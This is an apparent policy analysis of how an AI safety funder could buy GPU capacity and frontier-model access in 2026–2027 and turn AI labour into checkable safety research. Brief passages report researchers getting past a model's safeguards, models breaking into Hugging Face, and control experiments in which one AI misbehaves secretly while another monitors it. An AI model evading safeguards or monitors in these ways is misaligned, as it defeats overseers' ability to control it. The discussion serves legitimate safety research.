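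A team that reserves a cluster avoids both problems but has to commit for longer than it needs. Most large "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, want a contract of at least a year and prefer two or three, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that also brokers some rentals. The largest contracts run for four or five years and cover 50 to 100 megawatts (about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s) or more. AI companies take most of these. Large tenants also pay a good deal in advance. Microsoft, for example, paid 20% up front on a five-year contract worth $9.7 billion.

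By early December 2026, buyers could order as many as 20,000 GB300s for use from February, 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports. At $12 an hour for each chip, an order of that size costs about $175 million a month, or $1.05 billion over six months. A one-year minimum would double the bill to $2.1 billion, and the team would have to use or sublet the other six months. If a contract lasts C months at an hourly rent of c, and the team uses T months and sublets the rest at s, each hour it uses really costs

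[cC − s(C − T)] / T

If a team signs a one-year contract at $12 an hour, uses the chips for six months and sublets them at $8 for the rest, its net cost is $16 for each hour it uses. With a three-year contract, it is $32. If rents rise above $12, the team makes a profit on the months it sublets. A funder who signs a long contract to get six months of research is therefore also betting on what chips will rent for afterwards.

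Hourly rental carries no such commitment, but providers mainly use it to sell capacity that their contract customers haven't taken. They change the hourly price only occasionally, so when demand rises the chips usually run out before the price goes up. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had none. A funder can use hourly rental for experiments and to fill gaps, but could hardly plan to spend billions on it.

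API access is the fastest option to start using and needs no long contract. The AI company has already found the chips and bears the risk that their rent changes, but it decides how much to sell to any one customer. Spending $10 billion in six months is a rate of $20 billion a year, while Anthropic's annualized revenue from all its customers was just over $25 billion in March.

API prices have recently fallen while GPU rents have risen. According to a report by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, while the price of Anthropic's tokens, the word fragments that companies bill for, fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million (reproduced in SpaceX资讯, 2026, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*). Some of the fall in token prices may come from customers switching to cheaper models, so it is weak evidence about the price of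 the best model.

The next table compares the four routes. Sellers don't publish terms for a newly arrived nonprofit, so the last column is partly a judgement.

| Route | Lead time | Minimum contract | Deposit | Main price risk | Largest order for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and housing chips | Months in an existing building, about five years with a new grid connection | Binding order, often with a minimum volume | Deposit or non-refundable fee | Price may stay open until delivery, and chips lose value | As many as will fit in spare space |
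| Reserving a cluster | About 2 months in December 2026, 5 or 6 in March | Usually a year, 4 or 5 for the largest | Around 20% or more on large contracts | Rent for months the team doesn't need | About 20,000 GB300s, or $1 billion over six months |
| Renting by the hour | Hours, if chips are free | None | Little or none | Sudden increases | Perhaps a few hundred chips, fewer in a shortage |
| API use | Days | Usually none | Often prepaid credit | The company can change its prices | Whatever the company agrees to serve |

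A new customer may also pay more. According to the review of filings, Anthropic, which had no credit rating, pays about $2.37 million a year per megawatt of data-centre space, while Amazon pays about $1.22 million. A new nonprofit would look riskier to a landlord than either company unless it could show that it had the cash.

Cash might be a funder's best advantage. By August, neoclouds had promised customers $165 billion to $175 billion of building work but held only $45 billion to $50 billion to pay for it. A customer offering a year's rent in advance could probably get a better price or earlier access. The funder would then depend on a company short of cash staying in business, which is an uncomfortable risk for charities after the collapse of FTX.

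### The market in 2026

In October 2025, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, and most people in the industry expected older chips to keep getting cheaper as Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. By March 2026 the price was $2.35. AI agents and video generators were using far more computing power, and SemiAnalysis also blames the cost of memory. Server makers raised their prices by more than memory had cost them, so some operators delayed new clusters. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and some were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200.

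The shortage lasted through the summer. In July the neocloud CoreWeave raised its list prices by 25%. In August its rival Nebius said that it could sell all its 2027 capacity at current prices but was deliberately holding back. Of the 42 companies in the review of filings, 30 reported some constraint on supply.

Rents rose fastest in the autumn. Ornn, which publishes price indexes based on completed deals, put the rent for a B200 at $9.07 an hour in the week of 23 November. The percentages it reported imply that the rent rose from about $6.13 in late August to a peak of about $9.95 on 8 November, an increase of more than 60% in under eleven weeks. The B300 peaked in mid-October at about $14.30.

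Prices then fell, and by late November the B300 was down 24% from its peak, the H200 16% and the B200 9%. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company and rents out many of its chips, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on some 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX offered them to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the current price. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) gives the same account, but it relies on the same SemiAnalysis client report as Cailian Press.

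Other signs of a surplus followed within days. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* appeared around the end of November. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, from early December, quotes brokers who think some startups rented too much. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reports that one of these startups, which earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, has begun reselling capacity. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract.

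These reports do not establish a general surplus, because renters also sublet during shortages. In March, when hardly anyone could find a chip, SemiAnalysis had heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*, published in November, describes companies that were still struggling to rent enough chips. McKay also cites TechCrunch's finding that the main price indexes were fairly steady, although these mostly cover neoclouds and not the much larger cloud companies. In the week to 28 November, the price of the B200 rose again, by 4.7%.

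The best explanation for such large price swings is that few chips were available on short contracts. For most of 2026, AI companies and the big cloud providers took almost all new chips for up to five years at a time. So few contracts ran for under three years that a modest change in supply or demand could move their prices sharply.

That market is growing for three reasons, according to 凤凰网. An Nvidia programme with several neoclouds is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years. New US export rules have left about 300 more megawatts unrented, because operators can no longer rent it to their former customers abroad. Parekh also expects these rules to make more chips available inside the US for a while. SpaceX is building three gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short terms.

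### Why large clusters can stay scarce while small lots get cheaper

Musk responded to the reports of falling rents by posting that batches of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were becoming much more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk is not a neutral source, because SpaceX benefits if customers believe that prices are rising. Such rentals now bring in more than half of the company's revenue, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

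The claim is still plausible because companies train a large model across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results after every small step. If the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle. A training cluster therefore needs matching chips, fast networking and enough electricity on one site, so nobody can assemble one from spare servers in forty buildings. SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data centre to its others because of connection delays and mismatched chips. It instead rented the whole site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

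Inference is easier to divide. One copy of a model fits on a single server or rack, and a thousand copies working on different problems seldom need to exchange much data. Startups with too many chips offer small lots, which suit this work well.

A funder buying AI labour would mostly need inference, so it could use the cheaper kind of capacity. Research that involves training large models, such as testing whether a safety method survives further training, would compete for the scarce kind. But renting 240,000 chips in lots of 5,000 would mean negotiating 48 contracts, checking the security of each site, and running research across all of them. Even SpaceX is looking for outside capacity to run its Grok models, so that it can keep its own best data centre for training. It will only consider GB300s that are already switched on, with good software support and physical security, and a safety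 funder would want the same chips for the same reasons.

December's prices are also a poor guide to what chips will cost in the window. A funder planning in October 2025 would have expected rents to fall. One planning in March would have expected to find no chips, and one planning in early November to pay 60% more than in August. Forecasts for 2027 also conflict. Dell's chief operating officer expects demand to exceed supply by more than in 2026, while a senior trader at Goldman Sachs thinks oversupply is the main risk over the next few years.

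A more basic reason to expect higher prices is that the window opens when AI becomes good at research, and every AI company will then want more chips for its own research. Funders would start buying at the same time as everyone else. SemiAnalysis argued in the spring that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, chip rents can rise a long way before customers cut back. That argument looked weaker by the autumn. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, found that its customers' token spending grew only about 1.5% in August and September combined, after rising 42% in July, even though tokens were getting cheaper. Ramp's co-chief executive thinks many businesses already have AI that is good enough for their purposes, but AI companies trying to automate research would be much harder to satisfy.

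### What $10 billion would rent

Six months is 4,380 hours, so the number of chips a funder can rent for that long is the budget divided by 4,380 times the hourly price. The next table uses three prices. The first, $6.45 for a B200, is an assumption about 5% above the late-August level that Ornn's figures imply. The second, $9.52, comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which calls it an "implied" price for 28 November without naming the index or defining the term. It fits Ornn's completed deals fairly well, since a 4.7% rise implies a B200 price of $9.09 a week earlier, two cents from Ornn's figure. The third is SpaceX's asking price for small Blackwell clusters, about the same as its large customers paid.

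| Price per chip-hour | What it represents | Chips for six months |
|---|---|---|
| $6.45 | Assumed price before most of the autumn rise | 354,000 |
| $9.52 | Implied B200 price in late November | 240,000 |
| $10 to $12 | SpaceX's asking price for Blackwell | 228,000 to 190,000 |

If providers insist on one-year contracts, $10 billion rents 120,000 chips, half as many as it would for six months. If the chips arrive two months into the six-month window, the funder needs 360,000 chips instead of 240,000 to spend the money in the remaining four months, at $9.52 per chip-hour.

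These numbers are not enormous compared with the whole industry. The review of filings reports that Amazon's cloud business added 2 million GPUs in August alone, and an order of 240,000 would be 12% of that. Anthropic is paying $7.5 billion over six months for Colossus 1, so at least one company already rents on nearly this scale from a single supplier. The order is much larger relative to what a new buyer could find. It is twelve times the size of the 20,000-chip orders that buyers could place in early December. At the power needed for GB300s, 240,000 chips would use about 500 megawatts, more than half of the 900 megawatts that Nvidia's programme and the export rules are together adding to the market for shorter contracts.

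An order that large would push up the price. Suppose M chips are available on short contracts and nobody can add more within six months. Suppose also that other renters react to a higher price by using fewer chips, so that their total spending stays the same. The funder's budget, B, then comes on top of theirs, and the price rises from p to

p + B / (4,380 × M)

Other renters might also cut back less when prices rise, given SemiAnalysis's argument about high returns. The next table starts from $9.52 and includes a second case, in which a 1% price rise makes them use only 0.5% fewer chips. The market sizes are assumptions.

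| Chips on short contracts | New price if others' spending stays constant | Chips the funder gets | New price if others react half as strongly | Chips the funder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $14.09 | 162,000 | $17.46 | 131,000 |
| 1 million | $11.80 | 193,000 | $13.71 | 167,000 |
| 2 million | $10.66 | 214,000 | $11.69 | 195,000 |

The 900 megawatts of new capacity could hold about 430,000 GB300s. SpaceX's three gigawatts could hold another 1.4 million, though the company will keep many of those. The 2027 market probably lies within the table's range, so the order might raise prices by from about an eighth to more than four-fifths. In the middle row, the funder gets 19% to 30% fewer chips than the simple division gives.

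Everyone else renting on short contracts would also pay the higher price, including university laboratories and safety groups without a share of the reserve. A funder could limit the price increase by buying gradually or mixing chip types, since older H200s were about 28% cheaper than B200s in late November. It could also spend some of the money on API use, though the company selling it might then need more chips from the same suppliers.

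These figures suggest that a single order from a newcomer might reach $175 million a month, far less than the hypothetical $1 billion a month used for a rented cluster in the earlier calculation. The hypothetical lead time of five months matches the market in March 2026 but not in December.

### Protecting the reserve against dearer chips

A funder who keeps the reserve in cash can rent less computing power if rents rise before the window. The next table compares cash with three hedges, assuming that the rental price is $9.52 now and halves, stays the same or doubles by the time the funder needs chips. A forward contract fixes today's price for the whole order. An option costs 10% of the reserve and gives the funder the right, but not the obligation, to rent at today's price. The shares rise or fall by half the percentage change in rents. These terms are all invented, and the table leaves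 out the order's own effect on prices.

| What the funder holds | Chips if rents halve | Chips if rents stay the same | Chips if rents double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 480,000 | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Forward contract | 240,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Option | 432,000 | 216,000 | 216,000 |
| Shares | 360,000 | 240,000 | 180,000 |

The option looks best for a funder who mainly fears a shortage, because it avoids losing half the chips in the worst case in exchange for giving up a tenth of them in the other two. A real option could cost far more than 10%. The funder doesn't know when the window will open, so it would want the right to call for chips on any date, and the provider would have to keep them available. Pinsent Masons describes a rough equivalent for hardware buyers, a non-refundable fee that secures future supply, but the buyer still pays the final purchase price at shipment. Unless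 the contract fixes that price in advance, the fee doesn't protect the buyer if prices rise.

Forward contracts already exist, since SpaceX was offering H200s in November for delivery in 2027. But they require a date, and forecasts of when AI will automate research have moved by more than a year within months. A contract starting in February 2027 is no use for a window that opens in 2028, except as something to sublet. The provider must also survive and honor the contract. It has a reason to look for a way out if rents double, and it may go bankrupt if they halve. CoreWeave's interest rate rose from 2.25 to 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark in five months of 2026, so lenders were taking the risk of bankruptcy seriously. Some financial contracts pay out according to a price index and so don't depend on a particular provider delivering, but the money is little help if nobody has chips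 to rent.

Shares are the easiest hedge to buy and sell, but their prices follow rents only loosely. H100 rents had risen almost 40% by March 2026, yet SemiAnalysis noted that shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were near their lowest prices of the previous 6 to 12 months. Investors were worried about a future glut. Nvidia's share price depends on expected chip sales over many years as well as on current rents.

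Many donors who might build a reserve already have an AI hedge in their Anthropic or OpenAI shares. If chips become expensive because AI has become more useful, those shares will probably rise too. If the cause is a shortage of memory or electricity, AI companies will face higher costs, and the shares could fall just as the funder needs more money. These donors gain more from securing computing capacity than from buying Nvidia shares.

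A funder could also buy chips and rent them out until the window opens. This would protect it against high prices and shortages, and the rent would help pay for the chips. At $9.52 an hour, six months' rent comes to almost $42,000 a chip, before electricity and other costs. Owners can rent out older chips for a long time, and CoreWeave has rented out a chip from 2020 until 2029. But rents can fall quickly, as they did for the H200 in November, and the funder would bear that loss. It would also need space in a data centre and people to keep the machines running.

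Tenants will also not want to leave during a shortage. Suppose the funder rents out all its chips on three-month leases that end at evenly spread times. A third of the chips come free each month, so in a six-month window the funder gets the equivalent of four and a half months' use of the whole cluster. With one-year leases, it gets only one and a half months' use. Short leases would bring in somewhat less rent in a slack market, but without them the funder would be unable to use most of the cluster's capacity during the window.

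*Just Compute*, a proposal on a forum about charitable giving, calls for a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips, and give academics and other nonprofits time on them for safety research and other public-interest work. *Just Compute* also claims that buying chips would slow the leading AI companies by leaving fewer for them. The effect would be slight at this scale, because even 240,000 chips is a small number compared with what one large cloud company can add in a month.

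A commenter asked why one organisation should both run a data centre and choose who gets grants, when researchers could take the money and rent computing time wherever they liked. One reply was that computing time may be underpriced. If AI learns to automate valuable research, an hour on a GPU will be worth much more, and a nonprofit that already owns chips will benefit, unlike one holding dollars or ordinary cloud credits. The proposer conceded that running a data centre was probably too much overhead, but still liked having specialists handle the administration. Another commenter thought donors would prefer to support their favourite research directly, and someone replied that most large donors have no time to find and check research projects.

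The nonprofit could hedge without running a data centre itself. It could own chips in a commercial data centre, or rent a modest cluster on a long contract with the right to add more at an agreed price. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, already runs a small free cluster for safety researchers, with a support team, and its users have published many papers. New outside users currently need a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences to use it. The cluster has 256 A100s, which are older than the H100. The $10 billion order at late-November prices would be for more than 900 times as many chips, each much faster. Expanding a cluster like this to a few thousand modern chips would protect only a small part of a $10 billion reserve from rising rents. But it could shorten the lead time on the rest, because the nonprofit would have a record as a paying tenant, staff who know how to set up large numbers of machines,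 and researchers who already use them.

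## Whether outside funders could use the best models

A safety team with chips still needs a good model to run on them. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested that getting access to one might be the biggest challenge for an outside funder. A funder who owned thousands of GPUs would need a deal with an AI company to run its latest model on them, and a funder who used an API could buy only what the company chose to sell.

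### Why companies might stop selling

Cotra saw two obstacles. A company far ahead of its competitors could keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one, just good enough to beat theirs. Or it could still sell its best model, but at a price few could pay, because chips serving customers can't be used to build the next model. If using the chips for that work were worth three times what customers pay now, the company would want three times the price, and $10 billion would buy only as much AI labour as $3.3 billion does today.

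Even so, Cotra expected that anyone with enough money could buy AI labour at the start of the window. The leading companies would probably be within about a month of each other, as they more or less were in October 2025, and none seemed to have an advantage that competitors couldn't copy. A company that stopped selling would also give up revenue its investors were counting on. Wiblin added that it would struggle to reassure them by revealing that it had a secret superintelligence, because the news would leak.

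Cotra was much less sure about the later part of the window. If every company improves at the same steady percentage, a one-month lead always gives the same proportional advantage. If AI speeds up the work of improving AI, that percentage keeps rising, and so does the advantage from a one-month lead. Suppose a company's research ability is 1/m, where m is the number of months until its growth would in theory become infinite. A competitor one month behind has an ability of 1/(m + 1), so the leader is (m + 1)/m times as capable. That is 1.08 times with twelve months to go, 1.33 times with three, and twice as capable with one. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows how a leader could come to need its customers less even if its lead stayed at one month.

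### What happened in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first users were 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The public first got access to a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

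Anthropic chose organisations that look after software many people depend on, and money did not decide who got in. It gave the participants up to $100 million of free use, and planned to charge them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens afterwards. None of the 11 launch partners is an AI safety research group. A well-funded safety team would probably have waited nine weeks like everyone else.

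It would then have received Fable 5, a more restricted product that came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests which might help a hacker. Anthropic set them to block some harmless requests too. Researchers who study whether an AI could break out of a test environment may need the kind of help that the classifiers block. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners.

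Customers lost access to both models three days after the launch. The US government had ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not give details of the security concern.

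A report from Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Those 19 days are about a tenth of a six-month window. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a funder could have used a weaker one or switched to a competitor's.

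OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction in late June. The White House asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first US government request of its kind before a launch. OpenAI told the government who the partners were, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* to making this the normal way to release a model. Approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

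OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* describes the release as approved by the government, but a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies don't need permission and decide for themselves. Whether or not approval was needed, a funder left off the preview list had to wait those two weeks.

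OpenAI's work in mathematics comes closer to what Cotra feared. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts by a model that only it could use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Outside mathematicians could have afforded that much computing but could not buy access to the model. A week earlier, a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI had asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, warning of a "two-tier system" in which the companies advance faster than everyone else.

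OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly, and its previous model had reached customers fairly quickly. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described solutions found by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, using tokens that would have cost only about $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's API prices. About a month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced immediate access for a limited set of organisations and access for paying users within days. Some models never go on sale, though. According to Gizmodo, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

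| Model | Delay for the public | Who could use it meanwhile | Who restricted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9 weeks, until a model of the same class | About 50 organisations, with 150 more added in June | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days | No customers at first, then some US organisations with Mythos 5 | US government |
| GPT-5.6 | About 2 weeks | A small group whose names the government knew | OpenAI, at the government's request |
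| GPT-6 Astra | About a month after OpenAI published its first results | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's later mathematics model | Still unreleased on 7 October | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Cotra's expectation of early sales has been fairly accurate. Most of these models, or close equivalents, reached the public within about two months, and no developer charged a price that obviously reflected the value of the chips for research. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Mythos Preview's output tokens cost about four times as much, which would matter to a funder but is far from prohibitive.

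But fear of hacking caused the first three restrictions, and competition does little to prevent restrictions of that kind, because a government can forbid a company to sell access even when competition might push it to. A model good enough at programming to automate safety research will probably also be good at breaking into computers, so governments may restrict access at about the time the window opens.

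A nine-week delay before customers get a new model would reduce how much a funder could spend on using it. In the earlier calculation with invented inputs, API use absorbed $2.5 billion in a six-month window. That total falls to about $1.5 billion if the window opens when a company first has a capable enough model and customers get it nine weeks later. The funder could spend the rest on an older model, but the research might be worse.

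### Four ways to get access

A funder could sign an access agreement with an AI company before the window opens. To be of much use, the agreement would have to cover models the company uses internally and require access to each one within a set time after the company first uses it. It would also need to specify an amount of use and how the price is set, let named projects work with relaxed safeguards, and protect the right to publish.

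Parts of such an agreement already exist. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals, each covering its most capable available models and new ones as they come out. After the June order, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important models before release, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power. A safety funder has less to bargain with than a government, but a large prepaid order might interest a company that needs cash for chips.

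No contract would have kept Fable 5 running in June. A company far ahead of its competitors would also have the strongest reason to break a promise of access when funders needed it most, and damages awarded a year later would come after the window had closed. Agreements with two or three companies would be safer than an agreement with one, since the June order affected only Anthropic. Knowing in advance which researchers are US citizens might also help, because US organisations regained access first, but it would not help a group based abroad, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

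Companies also give model use away. The $100 million for Project Glasswing came to roughly $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations, and OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models. Gifts like these could help a small safety group a lot, and leave more of a reserve for staff and for research that companies don't want to support. But $100 million is only 1% of a $10 billion reserve. The company also chooses the recipients, and groups that judge its models may have to refuse free use for the same reason they refuse its shares. And the company could easily cut free use once it wanted every chip for its own research.

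Working inside the company avoids the delay and can include models that are never sold. A funder could pay independent researchers, rather than the company's own safety team, to work there temporarily under terms that let them publish. Redwood and METR researchers worked inside a company for six days after the Hugging Face breach. This approach would use little of the reserve, because the funder would pay only a handful of people and the company would supply the AI labour. The company would still decide how much to supply, and working inside doesn't guarantee access, since the June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

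The last option is an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. Once a team has the files, no company can withdraw them, raise the price or see what the team is working on. Researchers can also look inside the model and retrain it, which they usually can't do through an API. But the team has to find its own chips, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leading companies' models.

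How much this delay matters depends on the length of the window. If the best private model becomes good enough for safety research today and open-weight models are six months behind, open-weight models will become good enough just as a six-month window closes. In a twelve-month window, they would be useful for the second half. The delay could also grow if progress inside the companies accelerates.

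An older model may be good enough for easier work. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one software attack in the Amazon report, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has published the files of earlier Kimi models. Reproducing one simple attack is weak evidence that a model can help with research that needs new ideas, but many safety experiments consist largely of routine programming and repeated tests.

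The next table gives a rough judgement of how each option would have fared in 2026.

| Option | Mythos Preview | Withdrawal of Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 preview | Mathematics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Yes, if it covered restricted models | No | Only with the government's agreement | Yes, if it covered internal models |
| Donated use | For chosen partners | No | For approved partners | No |
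| Work inside the company | Yes | Perhaps, for US citizens | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model | Older model only | Older model, no interruption | Older model only | Older model only |

A funder could combine these cheaply by building its research tools to work with several models, including an open-weight one. If a company or government then cut off the best model, the team could keep working, though the quality of its work would fall. The team would need to test the tools on each model beforehand, since a method that works well with one may fail with another.

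### How much outside money would add

Even without donors, AI companies could assign far more computing power to safety than they do now. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff model described earlier to examine where that computing power should come from. The company in the model starts with 50% of its chips on research that makes AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Any additional chips for safety research have to come from the other two uses.

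A funder who buys API use is a customer, so its orders mostly compete for the computing power that serves customers, which may be a small share of the total. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing expenditure went on something other than paying customers. Suppose a company like this spends $50 billion on computing power in six months, and half of what it charges for API use covers the cost of the chips. A $10 billion order over those six months would then need $5 billion worth of computing power, or at least 37% of what the company uses to serve customers. The company would have to turn other customers away or take chips from its own research, and for the research chips it might charge the high price that Cotra feared.

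How much the order adds depends on what the company would have done by itself.

| Share the company gives to safety | Worth over six months | The funder's $5 billion in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as in Cotra's example of 100 researchers in 100,000 | $50 million | 100 times as much |
| 5%, Gan's starting point | $2.5 billion | Twice as much |
| 20% | $10 billion | Half as much |

The 20% in the last row matches the share of its computing power that OpenAI promised in 2023 to use for aligning superintelligence over four years. But the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. If a company's supply doubles every year, 20% of its 2023 supply is 2.5% of its 2026 supply.

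Companies could move computing power to safety without slowing their progress much. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. A company that moved a fifth of its capability research chips to safety would triple the share of its chips used for safety research, from 5% to 15%, and slow its progress by about 11%. If three companies of the assumed size did this, safety research would gain $15 billion of computing power in six months. A funder would have to pay $30 billion for the same amount through the API.

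Gan also compares what customers lose in each case. Customers lose service immediately if the chips are taken from them, but only wait longer for better models if the chips come from capability research. The larger the share that goes to research, the less a small cut delays it. With 73% of expenditure going to things other than serving paying customers, Gan finds that customers lose less when the chips come from capability research. Outside funders have trouble getting those chips, because a company can decline to sell.

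A funder might therefore achieve more by getting companies to commit computing power to safety than by buying it from them. Cotra doubted this would be easy. An agreement between companies to spend half their computing power on safety would probably run into antitrust law. If a law required them to do so, regulators would need deep technical knowledge to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, and Cotra thought they lacked that knowledge. Cotra hoped instead that companies would steadily raise the share of computing power they spend on safety as AI improved, and wanted them to report that share honestly.

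If companies do not make such commitments, Gan's results favour buying early. In the version where customers give up the equivalent of about two months' service over the whole takeoff, and the company does much of the extra safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers also give up less when the research is done early, because chips are worth less to them before the models improve. Cotra also expected the best models to be easiest to buy at the start of the window.

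A company might respond to a donor's safety research by doing less of its own. This seems most likely for work the company needs anyway, such as making its products follow instructions, because it could use the published results for free. A cutback is less likely for pandemic defence or research into the company's own failures, because the company would probably have spent little on them.

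## Turning more AI labour into safety research that can be trusted

A funder with money, chips and a good model still needs useful work for the AI systems to do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of an AI researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid experienced people. At that price, another $100 million would buy 25 million hours of AI labour, about as many hours as 12,500 people work in a year.

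The field would struggle to set that many useful tasks. In the same experiment, five AI researchers worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, so each problem took at most 240 hours of labour, or $960. They tried roughly 150 methods per problem and trained a small model for half an hour with each, which would add about $500 in chip rent at late-November prices. At these prices, $100 million would pay for more than 60,000 such runs, but the experiment covered only ten problems. The effect of the next $100 million depends on whether anyone can find work that stays useful at a much larger scale and can tell good results from bad.

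### Grants that grow with the evidence

Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the safety lab Apollo Research, has proposed using "scaling grants" to find such work. A scaling grant is a very large grant that a funder promises in advance for running a proven automated safety method at much greater scale. The research team starts with a small budget and plots its results against its spending. Before starting, the team agrees with the funder on what the plot must show to release the next payment. Hobbhahn's example has these stages.

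| Stage | Computing and model use | Staff and other costs | What releases the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $3 million | $2 million | A promising plan, ideally with some early evidence |
| Doubling up | $10 million | $4 million | The plot meets the agreed condition |
| Large scale | $100 million | $8 million | For example, four more points on the plot, with returns hardly falling |

Staff and other costs fall from 40% of the budget to 7%, so a small team could use this much money. A method that still worked at $100 million could go on to the last stage, at $1 billion, perhaps only a few months later. Hobbhahn wants funders to announce the offer publicly. Researchers have seen them spend cautiously for years and do not imagine that anyone would pay for such a project, and the people best suited to run one could easily start a company instead.

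A $10 billion reserve would cover about 93 grants of the largest size, few enough for today's grantmakers to study each one. But the funder would need 93 methods that had already passed the earlier stages. The first stage lasts a year in Hobbhahn's example, so a team that began when the window opened might still be spending its first-stage grant of $5 million when the window closed.

### Which research people could check

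Hobbhahn's candidate areas differ a good deal in how easily a person can tell whether the AI systems have done well.

Monitoring and control are the areas best suited to turning AI labour into trustworthy safety research. Researchers can plant failures in records of real AI work and count how many a monitor catches, or set one AI to misbehave secretly and another to stop it. Because they know the right answers, they can score millions of examples automatically. Hobbhahn considers this the most obvious use of a scaling grant, though his organisation, Apollo, is building a monitoring product and so has a commercial interest.

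An automated audit of a model's behaviour is almost as easy to check. An AI auditor puts the model into invented situations until it does something seriously wrong, and a person can then read the conversation. A tool called Petri already does this, but Hobbhahn finds its situations too unrealistic and too similar to each other.

Auditors can also search a model's internals for patterns of activity that correspond to a dangerous goal, but someone has to show that a pattern means what the auditor thinks it means. One critic of the proposal noted that even a well-behaved model needs some concept of terrible behaviour to recognise it, so finding that concept proves little.

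Tests of harmful tendencies measure what a model is inclined to do rather than what it can do. Hobbhahn suggests pairing each situation in a library of realistic ones with each failure on a list of feared failures, so 1,000 situations and 50 failures would give 50,000 tests. Producing that many is easy, but judging whether they are realistic and measure the right thing is much harder, because there is no simple count to improve.

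Conceptual research is the hardest to check and perhaps the most valuable. It covers questions such as how an AI might come to deceive its developers, and what evidence would rule that out. Hobbhahn finds current models surprisingly poor at it and suspects that they try to produce any answer rather than a good one. Training them to do better requires people who can grade their answers, and experts often disagree about which answers are good. Such training could also make AI better at other open-ended research, including research on building more capable AI. Hobbhahn would still fund attempts, expecting many to fail early.

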